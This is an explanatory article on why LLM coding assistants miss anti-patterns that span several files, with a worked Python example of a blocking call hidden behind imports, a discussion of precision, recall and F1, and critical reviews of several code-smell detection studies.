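# Why LLM coding assistants struggle to detect anti-patterns that span several files

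## What cross-file anti-patterns are and how their detection goes wrong

An anti-pattern is a recurring choice in the design or coding of software that looks reasonable but causes known harm. Some anti-patterns sit entirely inside one function, where a careful reader can spot them. A cross-file anti-pattern is one that a reader can confirm only by combining evidence from two or more files. For example, a call in one file can eventually reach a slow or unsafe operation in another, even though neither file looks wrong by itself.

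Developers increasingly leave this kind of reading to coding assistants, which apply a large language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text and code) to the developer's own code. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, report that 63.2% of professional developers use AI tools, and distinguish two modes of use. In autocomplete mode, the developer accepts suggestions line by line in the editor. In agentic mode, the developer describes a goal in ordinary language, and the tool writes and edits code across several files. An agent is a coding assistant that searches files and runs commands by itself over many steps, as Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code now do.

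Although an agent can in principle open every file it needs, agents in published tests still miss cross-file problems, report them incompletely, or report problems that do not exist. Newer models have since replaced many of the models tested.

Static analysers, the older tool for the job, check source code against fixed rules without running it. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, point out that experts write these rules by hand. That takes a lot of labour, and the analysers mainly find the kinds of problem that somebody foresaw. Language models can interpret what code is for without a rule, which is why many researchers have tried them on the same task.

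### Signs in one place and signs in several

Much of the research concerns code smells, which are visible signs in source code of likely design problems. According to Zhang, Wen and Tempero (2026), in *Analyzing Dependency Distribution Changes Arising from Code Smell Interactions*, Kent Beck introduced the term in the late 1990s and Martin Fowler popularised it by describing 22 smells. A smell need not be a bug, since smelly code can run correctly for years and cause trouble only when somebody has to change it. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) stresses that Beck and Fowler relied on informed human intuition to identify smells, and that later research has confirmed that people agree poorly on what counts as one.

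Long Method is about as local as a code smell can be, because all the evidence lies within one method. *Beyond Strict Rules* (Souza, Santana et al., 2026) defines it as a method (a function that belongs to a class) that is excessively long or takes on too many responsibilities. A detector can still get it wrong, because "too long" has no natural threshold. *The Influence of Code Smells in Efferent Neighbors on Class Stability* (Zhang, Wen and Tempero, 2026) leaves Long Method out of its ten smells for roughly this reason, since a long method with little nesting and few variables may be easy to understand.

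Shotgun Surgery has no single location in the code. Souza and colleagues define it as a change in one module that forces many small changes scattered across other modules. A module is a unit of code that other files can use, and in Python it is usually one file. To confirm the smell, a reader has to know what else would need editing. Zhang and colleagues define the same smell structurally, as a method called by too many other methods from many different classes. Code can meet the first definition without meeting the second. Suppose one function fetches product data and twenty files read a field called `price` from that data. Renaming the field means twenty edits, even if the function has only one caller.

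A cyclic dependency also involves several files. It is a closed chain of dependencies, which are directed links between pieces of code, such as a call from one to another. Larsen and Moghaddam count it among architectural smells, which are structural anti-patterns in a system's dependency graph. *PEP 810* (Galindo Salgado, Méndez Bravo and colleagues, 2025), a proposal to change the Python language, gives a two-file example. `module_a` calls a function of `module_b` while `module_a` is still loading, and `module_b` calls a function of `module_a` while `module_b` is still loading. The program fails, although the import and the call in each file look ordinary. In a companion example, the calls sit inside functions that run later, which removes the error but leaves the cycle in place.

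Warnings about single places in the code do not substitute for a view across files. Esposito and colleagues, cited by Larsen and Moghaddam, found that 33.8% of static-analysis warnings never occurred together with any architectural smell. In the stability paper, Zhang and colleagues mined a year of commits from 152 Java projects and found that smells in the classes a class depends on point to a risk of frequent or large edits that the class's own smells do not reveal.

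### A blocking call two files away

A hypothetical web application with four files shows what a detector has to do. It uses Python's asynchronous functions, which are defined with `async def`. A server runs many of these in a single thread, where an event loop switches between them whenever the running one pauses at an `await`. An ordinary function call contains no such pause, so if a request handler (the function that answers one visitor's request) makes an ordinary call that waits two seconds for the network, every other visitor served by that thread waits too.

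Python's *Developing with asyncio* advises against calling blocking code directly. This mistake is easy to make because many libraries offer only blocking calls. BBC R&D's *Python Asyncio Part 5* describes how its engineers ran into this problem several times with libraries that did not yet support asynchronous code.

```python
# handlers.py
import service

async def show_user(request):
    return service.find_user(request.query["id"])

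async def show_orders(request):
    return service.find_orders(request.query["id"])

async def show_invoice(request):
    return service.find_invoice(request.query["id"])

async def show_status(request):
    return service.find_status()


# service.py
import database

def find_user(user_id):
    return database.run_query("user", user_id)

def find_orders(user_id):
    return database.run_query("orders", user_id)

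def find_invoice(invoice_id):
    return database.run_query("invoice", invoice_id)

def find_status():
    return {"status": "running"}


# database.py
import os
import requests

DB_ADDRESS = os.environ["DB_ADDRESS"]

def run_query(table, key):
    reply = requests.get(DB_ADDRESS, params={"table": table, "key": key})
    return reply.json()


# reports.py
import database

async def monthly_report(request):
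    return "The next report appears on the first of the month."
```

Three handlers (`show_user`, `show_orders` and `show_invoice`) indirectly call `requests.get`, which blocks until it receives a response. `show_status` makes no network calls. `reports.py` imports the database module but never uses it. Someone reading only `handlers.py` sees four short functions and no sign of a network call.

A correct detector goes through five steps.

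1. **Resolve the imports.** `import service` leads to `service.py`, `import database` leads to `database.py`, and `import requests` leads outside the project to a third-party library. This can fail for dull reasons. For *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), researchers planted defects in proposed code changes and ran several static analysers on them. They had to throw out warnings from one analyser, Pylint, about imports that it could not resolve because nobody had installed the projects' dependencies.
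2. **Find the references.** An import makes a module available under a name, and a reference is a later use of that name. `service.py` refers to `database` three times. `reports.py` never does, so its import is an unreferenced import.
3. **Follow the calls.** The result is a call graph, a diagram with an arrow from each function to every function that it calls. One chain of arrows runs from `show_user` through `find_user` and `run_query` to `requests.get`. Two more run the same way from `show_orders` and `show_invoice`. The chain from `show_status` ends at `find_status`, which calls nothing.
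4. **Check for a guard.** A guard is code that makes a dangerous route safe. Python's documentation recommends `run_in_executor`, which runs a blocking function in a different thread, so a safe handler would contain `await loop.run_in_executor(None, service.find_user, request.query["id"])`. The guard could sit in any file along the chain. A search for the text `service.find_user` finds the safe and the unsafe version alike, so the detector has to look at how the handler uses the name.
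5. **List every place involved.** For `show_user` these are the handler, `find_user` and `run_query`. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark of bug-finding agents, makes this an explicit requirement: for a finding that spans several files, the instructions tell the agent to name all of them.

Detecting some anti-patterns also requires tracing a data flow, which is the route a value takes through assignments, calls and returns, possibly across files. The flow runs from a source, where the value enters, to a sink, where it can do harm. In the example, the visitor's `id` enters in `handlers.py`, becomes `user_id` in `service.py` and `key` in `database.py`, and ends in `requests.get`. The chain of calls is enough to detect the blocking problem, whatever the value is. To detect a security problem, such as a visitor hiding a command inside a database query, the detector has to follow the value itself.

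### Four reports and their scores

Suppose an assistant examines the four files for asynchronous handlers that block, and returns four reports.

| Handler | Files in the report | The assistant's explanation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| `show_user` | `handlers.py`, `service.py`, `database.py` | The handler waits on `requests.get` through `find_user` and `run_query` | Complete |
| `show_orders` | `handlers.py`, `service.py` | `find_orders` probably blocks | Partial |
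| `monthly_report` | `reports.py`, `database.py` | The file imports a module that makes blocking calls | False alarm |
| `show_status` | `handlers.py`, `service.py`, `database.py` | The status comes from `run_query` | False alarm |

There is no report about `show_invoice`, so the assistant has missed that instance altogether.

The `show_orders` entry is a partial detection, a report that includes only some of the places that make up an anti-pattern. Its conclusion is right, but a developer has to open `database.py` to confirm that anything blocks. The `monthly_report` entry is based only on an import.

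The `show_status` entry relies on a data flow that does not exist. Three functions next to `find_status` have similar names and do query the database, and the assistant assumed that `find_status` does too. Li and colleagues found a similar error in a language model's analysis of real code, the text editor Vim. Two Vim source files define a function with the same name and signature, each for a different operating system, and a third file calls that function twice in a row. The model matched the first call to one system's version and the second to the other's, although no single build of Vim contains both.

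Studies usually summarise detection results with precision, the share of reports that are right; recall, the share of real instances that the detector found; and F1, the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR / (P + R). Instead of precision, security studies often give the false discovery rate, which is the share of reported warnings that are wrong, or one minus precision.

With four reports and three real instances, everything turns on the partial one.

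| | Precision | Recall | F1 | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial report counts as wrong | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/7 (0.29) | 3/4 |
| Partial report counts as right | 2/4 | 2/3 | 4/7 (0.57) | 2/4 |

The same output scores twice as well under the lenient rule. *Fixed or Deleted?* uses a lenient rule, which counts a defect as detected if a tool reports at least one of the affected lines. In one Python change, the defect consisted of four broken calls. Pylint reported all four, while SonarQube, another static analyser, and a dedicated checker that the paper calls CA each reported one. All three count as detecting the defect. The paper states how many detections were partial (seven for CA), and readers need that figure to interpret the headline count.

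Detection can be scored more finely by counting the places the assistant listed in each chain. Each of the three chains in the example has three places: a handler, a service function and `run_query`. The assistant listed three places for `show_user`, two for `show_orders` and none for the third chain, so it covered five of nine.

Recall also depends on what counts as an instance. One could reasonably say that the application has a single problem, the blocking call in `run_query`, which affects three handlers. The `show_user` report alone would then give a recall of 1/1. Comparing recall figures between two studies therefore means little without knowing what each study counted as an instance and whether it gave credit for partial reports.

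### What an unreferenced import proves

The import in `reports.py` is weak evidence of the blocking problem. When Python imports `database.py`, it runs the whole file, which defines `run_query` but doesn't call it. `monthly_report` could block only if something called that function, and nothing in `reports.py` does.

The unused import is still a small fault of another kind. Astral's *unused-import (F401)* describes a rule in the static analyser Ruff that flags such lines because they add overhead when the program runs, risk creating import cycles and give readers more to keep in mind. The right report about `reports.py` would therefore describe a single-file problem and recommend deleting the line. If the anti-pattern in question were a cyclic dependency, the import would be real evidence, because an import links two files even if no code uses the imported name.

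Treating every unreferenced import as dead is also a mistake. Galindo Salgado and colleagues describe the most common exception, the registry pattern, in which a plugin file contains a line that adds the plugin to a central list. That line runs when another file imports the plugin, so deleting the import removes the plugin from the program, even though the importing file may never mention it again.

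Code that runs on import can also do harm. `database.py` reads the setting `DB_ADDRESS` as it loads, so if that setting is missing, the useless import stops `reports.py` from loading. If the programmer had put a test query at the top level of `database.py`, the import could also trigger a blocking network call.

Other exceptions depend on code in a different file. A package often imports names only so that its users can import them from one convenient place. Astral's documentation recommends writing such a re-export as `from module import member as member`, so that Ruff treats the import as deliberate. Galindo Salgado and colleagues mention that `foo.bar.Baz` can work in one file only because another file has imported `foo.bar`, so code elsewhere may need an import that looks useless where it is written.

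Lookup by name is even harder to detect. Another file could get `database` from `reports` with `getattr(reports, name)`, where `name` comes from a configuration file, and a search for `database.run_query` would miss that use.

Python 3.15, released on 9 October 2026, added the `lazy import` statement, which delays loading a module until the program first uses the imported name. If the program never uses the name, the module's code normally doesn't run. A command-line option can make ordinary imports lazy too, so whether `import database` in `reports.py` runs anything may depend on how someone starts the program, and that information isn't in any of the four files.

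### Three possible causes

The errors in the example could have different causes. One possibility is that the assistant never read the evidence. If it opened only `handlers.py` and `service.py`, we would expect a vague report about `show_orders`. An analysis has a truncated context when it stops before reaching the function, file or module that decides the question.

Sometimes the design of the tool or the test makes truncation unavoidable. The rule-based analyser in *LLM Code Smells* (2026) checks one file at a time, so it can warn that a call lacks a required setting when another module supplies it. The paper attributes most of the analyser's remaining errors to this single-file limit. Souza and colleagues gave their models the class around each method, which is enough to detect Long Method but leaves out most of the scattered callers that make up Shotgun Surgery.

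The assistant may also have had the evidence and misjudged it. `find_status` is two lines long, so an assistant that read it and still reported a database query made a reasoning error. Li and colleagues describe a clear example from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. A C function allocates memory at line 2770, returns early at line 2785 and releases the memory at line 2831. Claude Code had evidently seen the release, because it cited it as the reason the early return was safe, but the program never reaches line 2831 on that path.

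Most cases are less clear. In another example from the study, Claude Code warned that a function in the Linux kernel can fail without releasing memory, but the function that calls it releases that memory. Li and colleagues classify this as truncated context, but the warning would look the same whether the agent never opened the caller or opened it and misunderstood which function was responsible for the memory. A log of the files the agent opened would help distinguish these explanations, as would repeating the test with all the relevant code in the prompt.

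The remaining possibility is that the assistant read the code correctly and the dispute is about what counts as a smell. Souza and colleagues asked at least two people to rate each candidate from 1 (definitely not a smell) to 5 (definitely a smell), and counted it as a smell if the average exceeded 3. With two raters, scores of 3 and 4 make the code a smell but scores of 2 and 4 do not, so a one-point difference in one rater's score can decide whether a model's report counts as correct or as a false alarm.

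The blocking call is open to the same kind of dispute. If the database responds within a few milliseconds and the application has ten users, a developer might reasonably say that none of the three handlers has a problem worth fixing. On that view the code contains no real instances, so the assistant's precision falls to 0/4 and its recall is undefined.

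## Nine code smells in 30 Java projects, checked against developers' judgement

Souza and colleagues, whose definitions of Long Method and Shotgun Surgery appear above, also tested how well four language models detect these and seven other smells in code from 30 popular Java projects on GitHub. They compared the models' answers with the ratings of 76 people and the output of four static analysers. The models did well on smells that are visible in the size or structure of a single class, and badly on Refused Bequest and Shotgun Surgery. The bad scores are harder to interpret than the good ones because the models were not given the rest of the project.

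### How the test worked

The study tested OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Meta's Llama-3.3, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, and a model it calls DeepSeek-R1. The last is a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its much larger R1, so its scores are a poor guide to how the full R1 would perform. All four are well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

For each smell, the team picked one candidate from each project and dropped two duplicates from the resulting 270, which left only 29 or 30 test cases per smell. They deliberately included both smelly and clean code. The candidates came from a dataset the team had built earlier with the same four static analysers (JDeodorant, JSpIRIT, Organic and PMD), using two for each smell.

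Six of the nine smells are method-level, but the models received the whole class containing the method. The prompt described the task as analysing one Java file, defined one smell, and included four guiding questions, mostly based on a textbook by Lanza and Marinescu. For Large Class, the questions covered whether the class centralises too much of the system, whether its methods belong together, whether it relies on other classes' data, and whether it is large and complex.

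The prompt may have hurt two of the models by asking for step-by-step answers before a conclusion while also telling the model to start its reply with yes or no. GPT-5 mini and the DeepSeek model reason before they write a reply, so the order matters little for them. Llama-3.3 and Qwen2.5-Coder have no such stage, so they gave their verdict before working through the steps, which could then only justify it.

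The 76 raters, whom the paper calls developers, were final-year computer science students. After a one-hour lecture on code smells, each rated about ten classes, for a total of 758 ratings.

### Scores for each smell

A Large Class has too many responsibilities or too many lines. A Data Class has fields and methods to read and write them, but little other behaviour. A method with a Long Parameter List requires its callers to pass too many values. A method with Feature Envy uses the members of other classes more than those of its own class. A method with Intensive Coupling interacts heavily with one or a few other classes, while one with Dispersed Coupling depends lightly on many. A subclass with Refused Bequest overrides or ignores most of the behaviour it inherits from its parent class.

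The table gives F1 scores. "True cases" are the candidates that the students' ratings confirmed. The last column shows the F1 a detector would get by answering yes to every candidate, and is not from the study.

| Smell | True cases | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | Llama-3.3 | Qwen2.5-Coder | Best static analyser | Always yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Class | 17 of 29 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.78 (PMD) | 0.74 |
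| Large Class | 20 of 30 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.73 (JSpIRIT) | 0.80 |
| Long Method | 25 of 30 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.84 (Organic) | 0.91 |
| Intensive Coupling | 19 of 30 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.67 (JSpIRIT) | 0.78 |
| Dispersed Coupling | 18 of 30 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 (JSpIRIT) | 0.75 |
| Feature Envy | 16 of 29 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.63 (Organic) | 0.71 |
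| Long Parameter List | 16 of 30 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.73 (Organic) | 0.70 |
| Shotgun Surgery | 16 of 30 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.69 (JSpIRIT) | 0.70 |
| Refused Bequest | 10 of 30 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.45 (JSpIRIT) | 0.50 |

(The paper gives JSpIRIT 0.63 on Large Class, but its own precision and recall for that entry work out to 0.73.)

The models' clearest success was on Data Class, where all four beat every analyser. Llama-3.3 and Qwen2.5-Coder did nearly as well on Large Class. No model reached 0.40 on Refused Bequest. On Shotgun Surgery, the models scored between 0.00 and 0.63, and the best analyser was only slightly ahead of the best model.

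The last column shows why an F1 near 0.70 is unimpressive here. If T of N candidates are true cases, a detector that always answers yes has a recall of 1 and a precision of T/N, so its F1 is 2T / (T + N). For Shotgun Surgery that is 32/46, or 0.70, which is higher than any model or analyser scored. For Long Method it is 0.91. GPT-5 mini did well on Long Method, finding 20 of the 25 true cases with one false alarm, but it still scored below 0.91 because only five candidates were clean and F1 doesn't count clean code correctly left unflagged.

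Real projects contain a far larger share of clean code than this sample, in which more than half of the candidates are smelly. The 30 projects have 385,046 methods, and the group's earlier dataset lists 3,459 smells. Precision measured on this sample will therefore be much higher than in daily use.

### Swapped labels for precision and recall

The study's main results table appears to have its precision and recall labels swapped, which would make a model that misses smells look like one that raises false alarms, and vice versa. Recall is the share of true cases a model finds, and Feature Envy has 16 true cases, so its recall must be a whole number of sixteenths. The "recall" row contains 0.58, 0.42 and 0.55, which are not possible values. The "precision" row contains 0.50, 0.06, 0.94, 0.81 and 0.75, which are 8, 1, 15, 13 and 12 sixteenths. The "precision" entries for the other eight smells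 fit their true-case counts in the same way. Swapping precision and recall does not change F1. The May 2026 revision still has the same labels.

Correcting them changes how to interpret several detectors' results. GPT-5 mini's 0.06 on Feature Envy is its recall. It flagged two of the 29 candidates and was right about one, so nearly all of its errors were misses. Llama-3.3 erred the other way, flagging 26 of the 29. It caught 15 of the 16 true cases and raised 11 false alarms. Its F1 of 0.71 is the highest of any detector on this smell, but always answering yes would give the same score.

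The swap also undermines Souza and colleagues' advice to use Organic for Long Parameter List. They recommend it for its perfect precision and suggest that choosing tools this way spares developers false alarms, but its perfect score is for recall. Organic flagged 28 of the 30 candidates, and 12 of those 28 were false alarms.

The models seem strong on Long Method, and their errors there were mainly missed cases. Qwen2.5-Coder and the DeepSeek model each found 13 of the 25 true cases and raised one false alarm.

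### What the Shotgun Surgery scores can and cannot tell us

The models' input lacked most of the callers needed to identify Shotgun Surgery. Without them, even a perfect reasoner would have to guess. The experiment therefore cannot confirm Souza and colleagues' suggestion that the smell needs a kind of holistic reasoning that current models rarely manage, though they may be right.

The results look a lot like guessing. GPT-5 mini flagged 19 classes and was right about 11 (58%), while picking classes at random would have been right 53% of the time. JSpIRIT also flagged 19 and was right about 12, so the best analyser beat the best model on this smell by one class. The DeepSeek model and Llama-3.3 flagged fewer classes and had four false alarms each, but they missed seven and eight of the 16 true cases, respectively, and Qwen2.5-Coder found none.

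The answer key is a further problem because, as the paper describes it, the students also rated the code of a class. Their verdicts on Shotgun Surgery were presumably impressions of how much other code might depend on the class's methods. JSpIRIT did not do well either, although an analyser that processes a whole project can count callers. Perhaps its rule is poor, or perhaps the students could not see the callers it had counted, in which case a model with full access to the project might also have scored badly.

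All four models accept at least 128,000 tokens (word fragments) of input. *Benchmarking LLM for Code Smells Detection* (Sadik and Govind, 2025) estimates five to ten tokens per line of code. Even at ten tokens per line, the full source of 12 of the 30 projects would have fitted into a single prompt. HikariCP, for instance, has 4,530 lines. Running those 12 projects twice, once with the class alone and once with the full source, would have helped to show whether errors came from missing input or bad judgement. Later controlled experiments do supply all the relevant code, and current agents can open the calling files themselves.

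### Where the raters and the models disagreed

Missing input explains some of the other failures less well. The paper describes two cases that the students and the static analysers flagged but all four models classified as clean.

In the first, from the library fastjson, an interface declares methods that each take four values: a numeric code, an owner, a name and a description. The students called this a Long Parameter List. Souza and colleagues offer several explanations for why the models disagreed, including that the code looks like a concise declaration for other programmers to use and that the models had no wider project context. But the parameter count is visible in the code itself. The simplest explanation is that the models did not treat four parameters as too many, and plenty of programmers would agree. Llama-3.3 flagged 26 of the 30 candidates for this smell, so it rarely rejected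 one.

The second case, from the build server Jenkins, is a class called `LineTransformationOutputStream`, which the students rated as Refused Bequest. It extends Java's standard `OutputStream`, handles text line by line, and contains a nested class that passes `flush` and `close` on to another stream. The evidence was available to the models because the parent class is part of Java itself and will have appeared many times in their training data. The paper suggests that the models accepted the inheritance because the class still does what a stream should do. That is also a reasonable defence of the code, since Java's own `FilterOutputStream` passes the same two calls on to another stream.

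So at least some of the "misses" are disagreements about the smell. Other research gives reason to expect such disagreement. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Machine Learning Algorithms on Detecting Code Smells for Different Developers*, 40 developers each judged the same 15 code snippets. On average, the machine-learning detectors could not reach high accuracy for developers who saw smells differently, and the results depended heavily on both the type of smell and the person judging. *Analysing Agreement Among Different Evaluators in God Class and Feature Envy Detection* treats agreement among people, among tools, and between people and tools as separate things to measure ("God Class" is another name for Large Class).

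The averaged ratings in the answer key hide this variation. The raters' experience also matters, and Souza and colleagues acknowledge that most of the students had limited professional experience and only fair familiarity with detecting smells. Someone who has maintained a large Java system for ten years may worry less about a method with four parameters and more about one with 200 callers.

Static analysers also depend on human judgement. Ghadimi, Şahin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Java Code Smell Detection* that existing detectors need either hand-tuned thresholds or labelled training data. In both cases, a particular group of people has already decided what counts as a smell.

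### Letting six detectors vote

Souza and colleagues also combined the detectors by voting. For each smell, the four models and the two relevant analysers had one vote each, and three of the six votes were enough to report it. The next table compares this scheme with the best single detector for each smell, in numbers of classes. The counts for the single detectors are calculated from the published figures, after correcting the precision and recall labels.

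| Smell | Best single detector | True cases it found | Its false alarms | True cases the vote found | The vote's false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Class | Llama-3.3 | 16 of 17 | 3 | 17 | 4 |
| Large Class | Llama-3.3 | 19 of 20 | 4 | 20 | 3 |
| Long Method | GPT-5 mini | 20 of 25 | 1 | 21 | 1 |
| Intensive Coupling | DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 15 of 19 | 3 | 17 | 8 |
| Dispersed Coupling | JSpIRIT | 16 of 18 | 10 | 16 | 6 |
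| Feature Envy | Llama-3.3 | 15 of 16 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Long Parameter List | Organic | 16 of 16 | 12 | 14 | 11 |
| Shotgun Surgery | JSpIRIT | 12 of 16 | 7 | 11 | 5 |
| Refused Bequest | JSpIRIT | 5 of 10 | 7 | 3 | 7 |

The vote helped most on Dispersed Coupling, where it kept all of JSpIRIT's correct reports and removed four false alarms. It gained one class each on Large Class and Long Method. It did worse than the best single detector on Feature Envy and Refused Bequest.

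With the swapped labels corrected, the vote found more true cases than the best single detector on four of the nine smells, the same number on one and fewer on four. The paper reports that the vote had the best recall on seven, but that figure depends on the swapped labels.

Voting can discard correct detections, as it did for Refused Bequest in the Jenkins case. Both analysers flagged a class that the students had marked as smelly, but none of the four language models did, so the class fell short of the three votes it needed. Voting works when detectors make different mistakes. Here the four models read the same class with the same prompt, so they would tend to fail together on a smell that needs other files to detect.

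Overall, the vote found 131 of the 157 true cases with 57 false alarms, while the best single detectors found 134 with 58. That is a decent result, because nobody knows in advance which detector will be best for which smell. It probably overstates the vote's accuracy somewhat, though, because the team chose the three-vote threshold after trying others against the same students' ratings. A fair test would apply the rule to projects that weren't used to choose it.

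To keep costs down, Souza and colleagues suggest running a model only on recently changed files, high-risk modules or code that an analyser has already flagged. Checking only flagged code can remove false alarms, but it cannot recover cases the analyser missed. On Shotgun Surgery, JSpIRIT missed four of the 16 true cases and Organic missed nine.

### Earlier tests, and what has changed

Earlier work also found that LLMs struggle with context-dependent smells. Souza and colleagues summarise a 2024 experiment in which Silva and colleagues asked ChatGPT to find four classic smells. ChatGPT was more accurate when the prompt named the smells, but it still had difficulty with the more complex cases.

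Sadik and Govind compared OpenAI's GPT-4.0 with DeepSeek-V3 in April 2025. They wrote a small restaurant management program in Java, JavaScript, Python and C++, annotated its code smells, then removed the annotations and asked each model to find and classify the smells. They put Shotgun Surgery in a category called Change Preventers, in which one change forces edits in many places. GPT-4.0 found 5 of the 195 annotated instances in that category, and DeepSeek-V3 found 2. In the other four categories together, GPT-4.0 found 163 of 264 and DeepSeek-V3 found 115.

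The models detected some smells that involve several classes. GPT-4.0 found all 21 Message Chains, in which code calls one object to get another, then a third, and so on. The whole chain is usually on one line, so a model can spot it without opening the other classes. Neither GPT-4.0 nor DeepSeek-V3 found any of the five cases of Feature Envy. GPT-4.0 also found none of the seven cases of Refused Bequest, while DeepSeek-V3 found three but raised 15 false alarms.

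Sadik and Govind attribute the low recall to smells that require context and architectural understanding. Their program is small enough to fit into one prompt (the Python file for its `Pizza` class has 114 lines), but their description doesn't make clear whether each prompt held one class or the whole program. The answer key may also lower recall. A program of about ten classes can hardly contain 49 separate Change Preventers in each language, so the key probably counts every affected place as an instance. A model that correctly described such a problem once would then miss most of the instances. DeepSeek-V3 found none of the 22 Large Classes and raised exactly 22 false alarms for that smell, which also looks like a labelling mismatch.

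Later tests vary the input more deliberately. *Attentionsmelling*, for example, tested GPT-4o on Long Method, God Class and Feature Envy in four stages, starting with a prompt that contained only the name of the smell and then refining the instructions and the context.

*SmellBench* (2026) also changes the task by testing agents on refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does. Its smells include Feature Envy and God Class, and the repairs often span several functions, classes or files. To fix Feature Envy, an agent has to find the misplaced method, work out which class should own it, move it there, and update the dependencies between the classes.

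## Tests in which the model is given all the code it needs

The nine-smell test could not show whether the models failed on Shotgun Surgery because the prompt left out the callers or because the models reasoned badly. Other researchers avoided this ambiguity by giving the model all the relevant code. Models from 2025 still made errors, but the better ones seldom reported a dependence that did not exist. They did much worse when they had to find every instance themselves.

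### Java classes with planted design flaws

*Efficient Interns or Senior Engineers* (Saad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested two design concepts. Coupling is how strongly modules depend on one another, and cohesion is how closely the parts of one module belong together. Programmers usually want low coupling and high cohesion. Coupling is the one that spans files, because Java projects normally keep each main class in its own file.

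To avoid arguments about what counts as a flaw, the team took code from 210 open-source Java projects and damaged it automatically. For coupling, they looked for classes that receive a helper object from outside and made them build the object themselves, as in this made-up example:

```java
// Before: Report works with any kind of printer
class Report {
    private final Printer printer;
    Report(Printer printer) { this.printer = printer; }
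}

// After: Report always builds a LaserPrinter
class Report {
    private final Printer printer = new LaserPrinter();
}
```

Two variants hide the flaw a little better. In one, the constructor still accepts a printer but ignores it. In the other, the class gets its object by calling a method of the concrete class. The team then deleted all method bodies except those of constructors, to remove any accidental coupling, and added unrelated classes to the prompt as distractors.

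To test cohesion, the researchers copied a class whose methods all belonged together, gave the copy a random name, and inserted methods and fields from one to nine unrelated classes. They kept the method bodies in this test.

The model received one of three levels of help in each prompt. In verification, it had to say whether the class pairs in a list were tightly coupled, or whether a given pair of methods was cohesive. In guided generation, it received one class or method and had to name everything that belonged with it. In open-ended generation, it received only the code and had to list all coupled pairs or sort all methods into groups.

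The models were GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and three DeepSeek-R1 versions with 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters. All five are small or low-cost, and none of the DeepSeek versions is the full R1. The table shows their scores with the least added noise. Coupling scores are averages over the three ways of planting the flaw. All scores are F1 except those for open-ended cohesion, which use the adjusted Rand index, a measure of how well two groupings of the same items agree (1 for identical groupings, about 0 for chance).

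| Model | Coupling, verification | Coupling, guided | Coupling, open-ended | Cohesion, verification | Cohesion, guided | Cohesion, open-ended (Rand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B) | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
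| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.47 |

GPT-5 Nano is the most striking case. It was among the best at confirming a coupled pair and by far the worst at finding one unprompted, with a drop of about 67%. (Saad and colleagues also give a drop of 75% for it and compare that with 32% for the 70B model. The 75% is an average over all noise levels, while the 32% matches the lowest level only, so the two are not comparable.)

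Part of the open-ended gap may come from how coupling is defined. `Report` still depends on the `Printer` interface after the change, but the answer key accepts only the pair `Report` and `LaserPrinter`, so a model that listed `Report` and `Printer` as coupled would have raised a false alarm.

Seven people with Java experience completed a sample of the same tasks. They roughly matched the best models at verifying coupling and did better than them on everything else. On open-ended coupling they scored 0.78 against 0.69 for the best model at low noise, and 0.48 against 0.38 at high noise. Each of these figures is based on at most seven tasks.

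### What the unrelated classes did to the scores

Saad and colleagues conclude that reasoning about coupling is fragile under noise, while reasoning about cohesion is robust. When verifying coupling, GPT-5 Nano fell from 0.96 when 10% of the classes were distractors to 0.79 when 90% were, and the 14B model fell to 0.50. When verifying cohesion, the 70B model scored 0.83 at both the lowest and the highest noise level.

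The coupling result is weaker evidence than it looks, because adding distractors also reduced the share of tested pairs that were coupled, from about 90% to about 10%. A detector that always answers yes would therefore score 0.95 with the fewest distractors, above the 70B model's 0.90, and 0.18 with the most. A detector that judges 95% of pairs correctly regardless of the number of distractors would fall from 0.97 to 0.79. GPT-5 Nano's verification scores fell almost exactly this way, so they are not evidence that the extra classes confused it.

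The open-ended scores fell further. The 70B model went from 0.59 to 0.27, Gemini from 0.55 to 0.21 and GPT-5 Nano from 0.32 to 0.11. Some of the drop probably has the same cause, since each false alarm lowers the score more when a prompt has fewer real pairs, and human scores fell too, by 38%. But here the models' reasoning traces (the text they write before answering) also show a real failure.

For the three DeepSeek models, the team measured the share of classes in the prompt that the reasoning trace mentioned. In verification and guided generation, the share was usually above 90%. In open-ended generation, it fell as distractors increased, to about 70% for the 14B model and 61% for the 70B model. The traces for open-ended generation were also shorter than those for guided generation, although the open-ended task is harder. A model can evidently leave much of the code unexamined even when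 all of it is in the prompt.

The number of classes a model mentions is only a rough measure of what it has examined. At the highest noise level, the 70B model mentioned fewer classes than the 14B model but scored slightly better (0.27 against 0.24).

The reason the models stop early is uncertain. Saad and colleagues suggest that the number of possible pairs overwhelms them, since 10 classes make 45 pairs and 50 classes make 1,225. But the models didn't need to check pairs in this test, because each planted flaw was visible in a field or constructor of one class. Reading every class once would have been enough. In 20 traces the team read, the models planned to go through the items one at a time, but the plan broke down as the number of classes grew.

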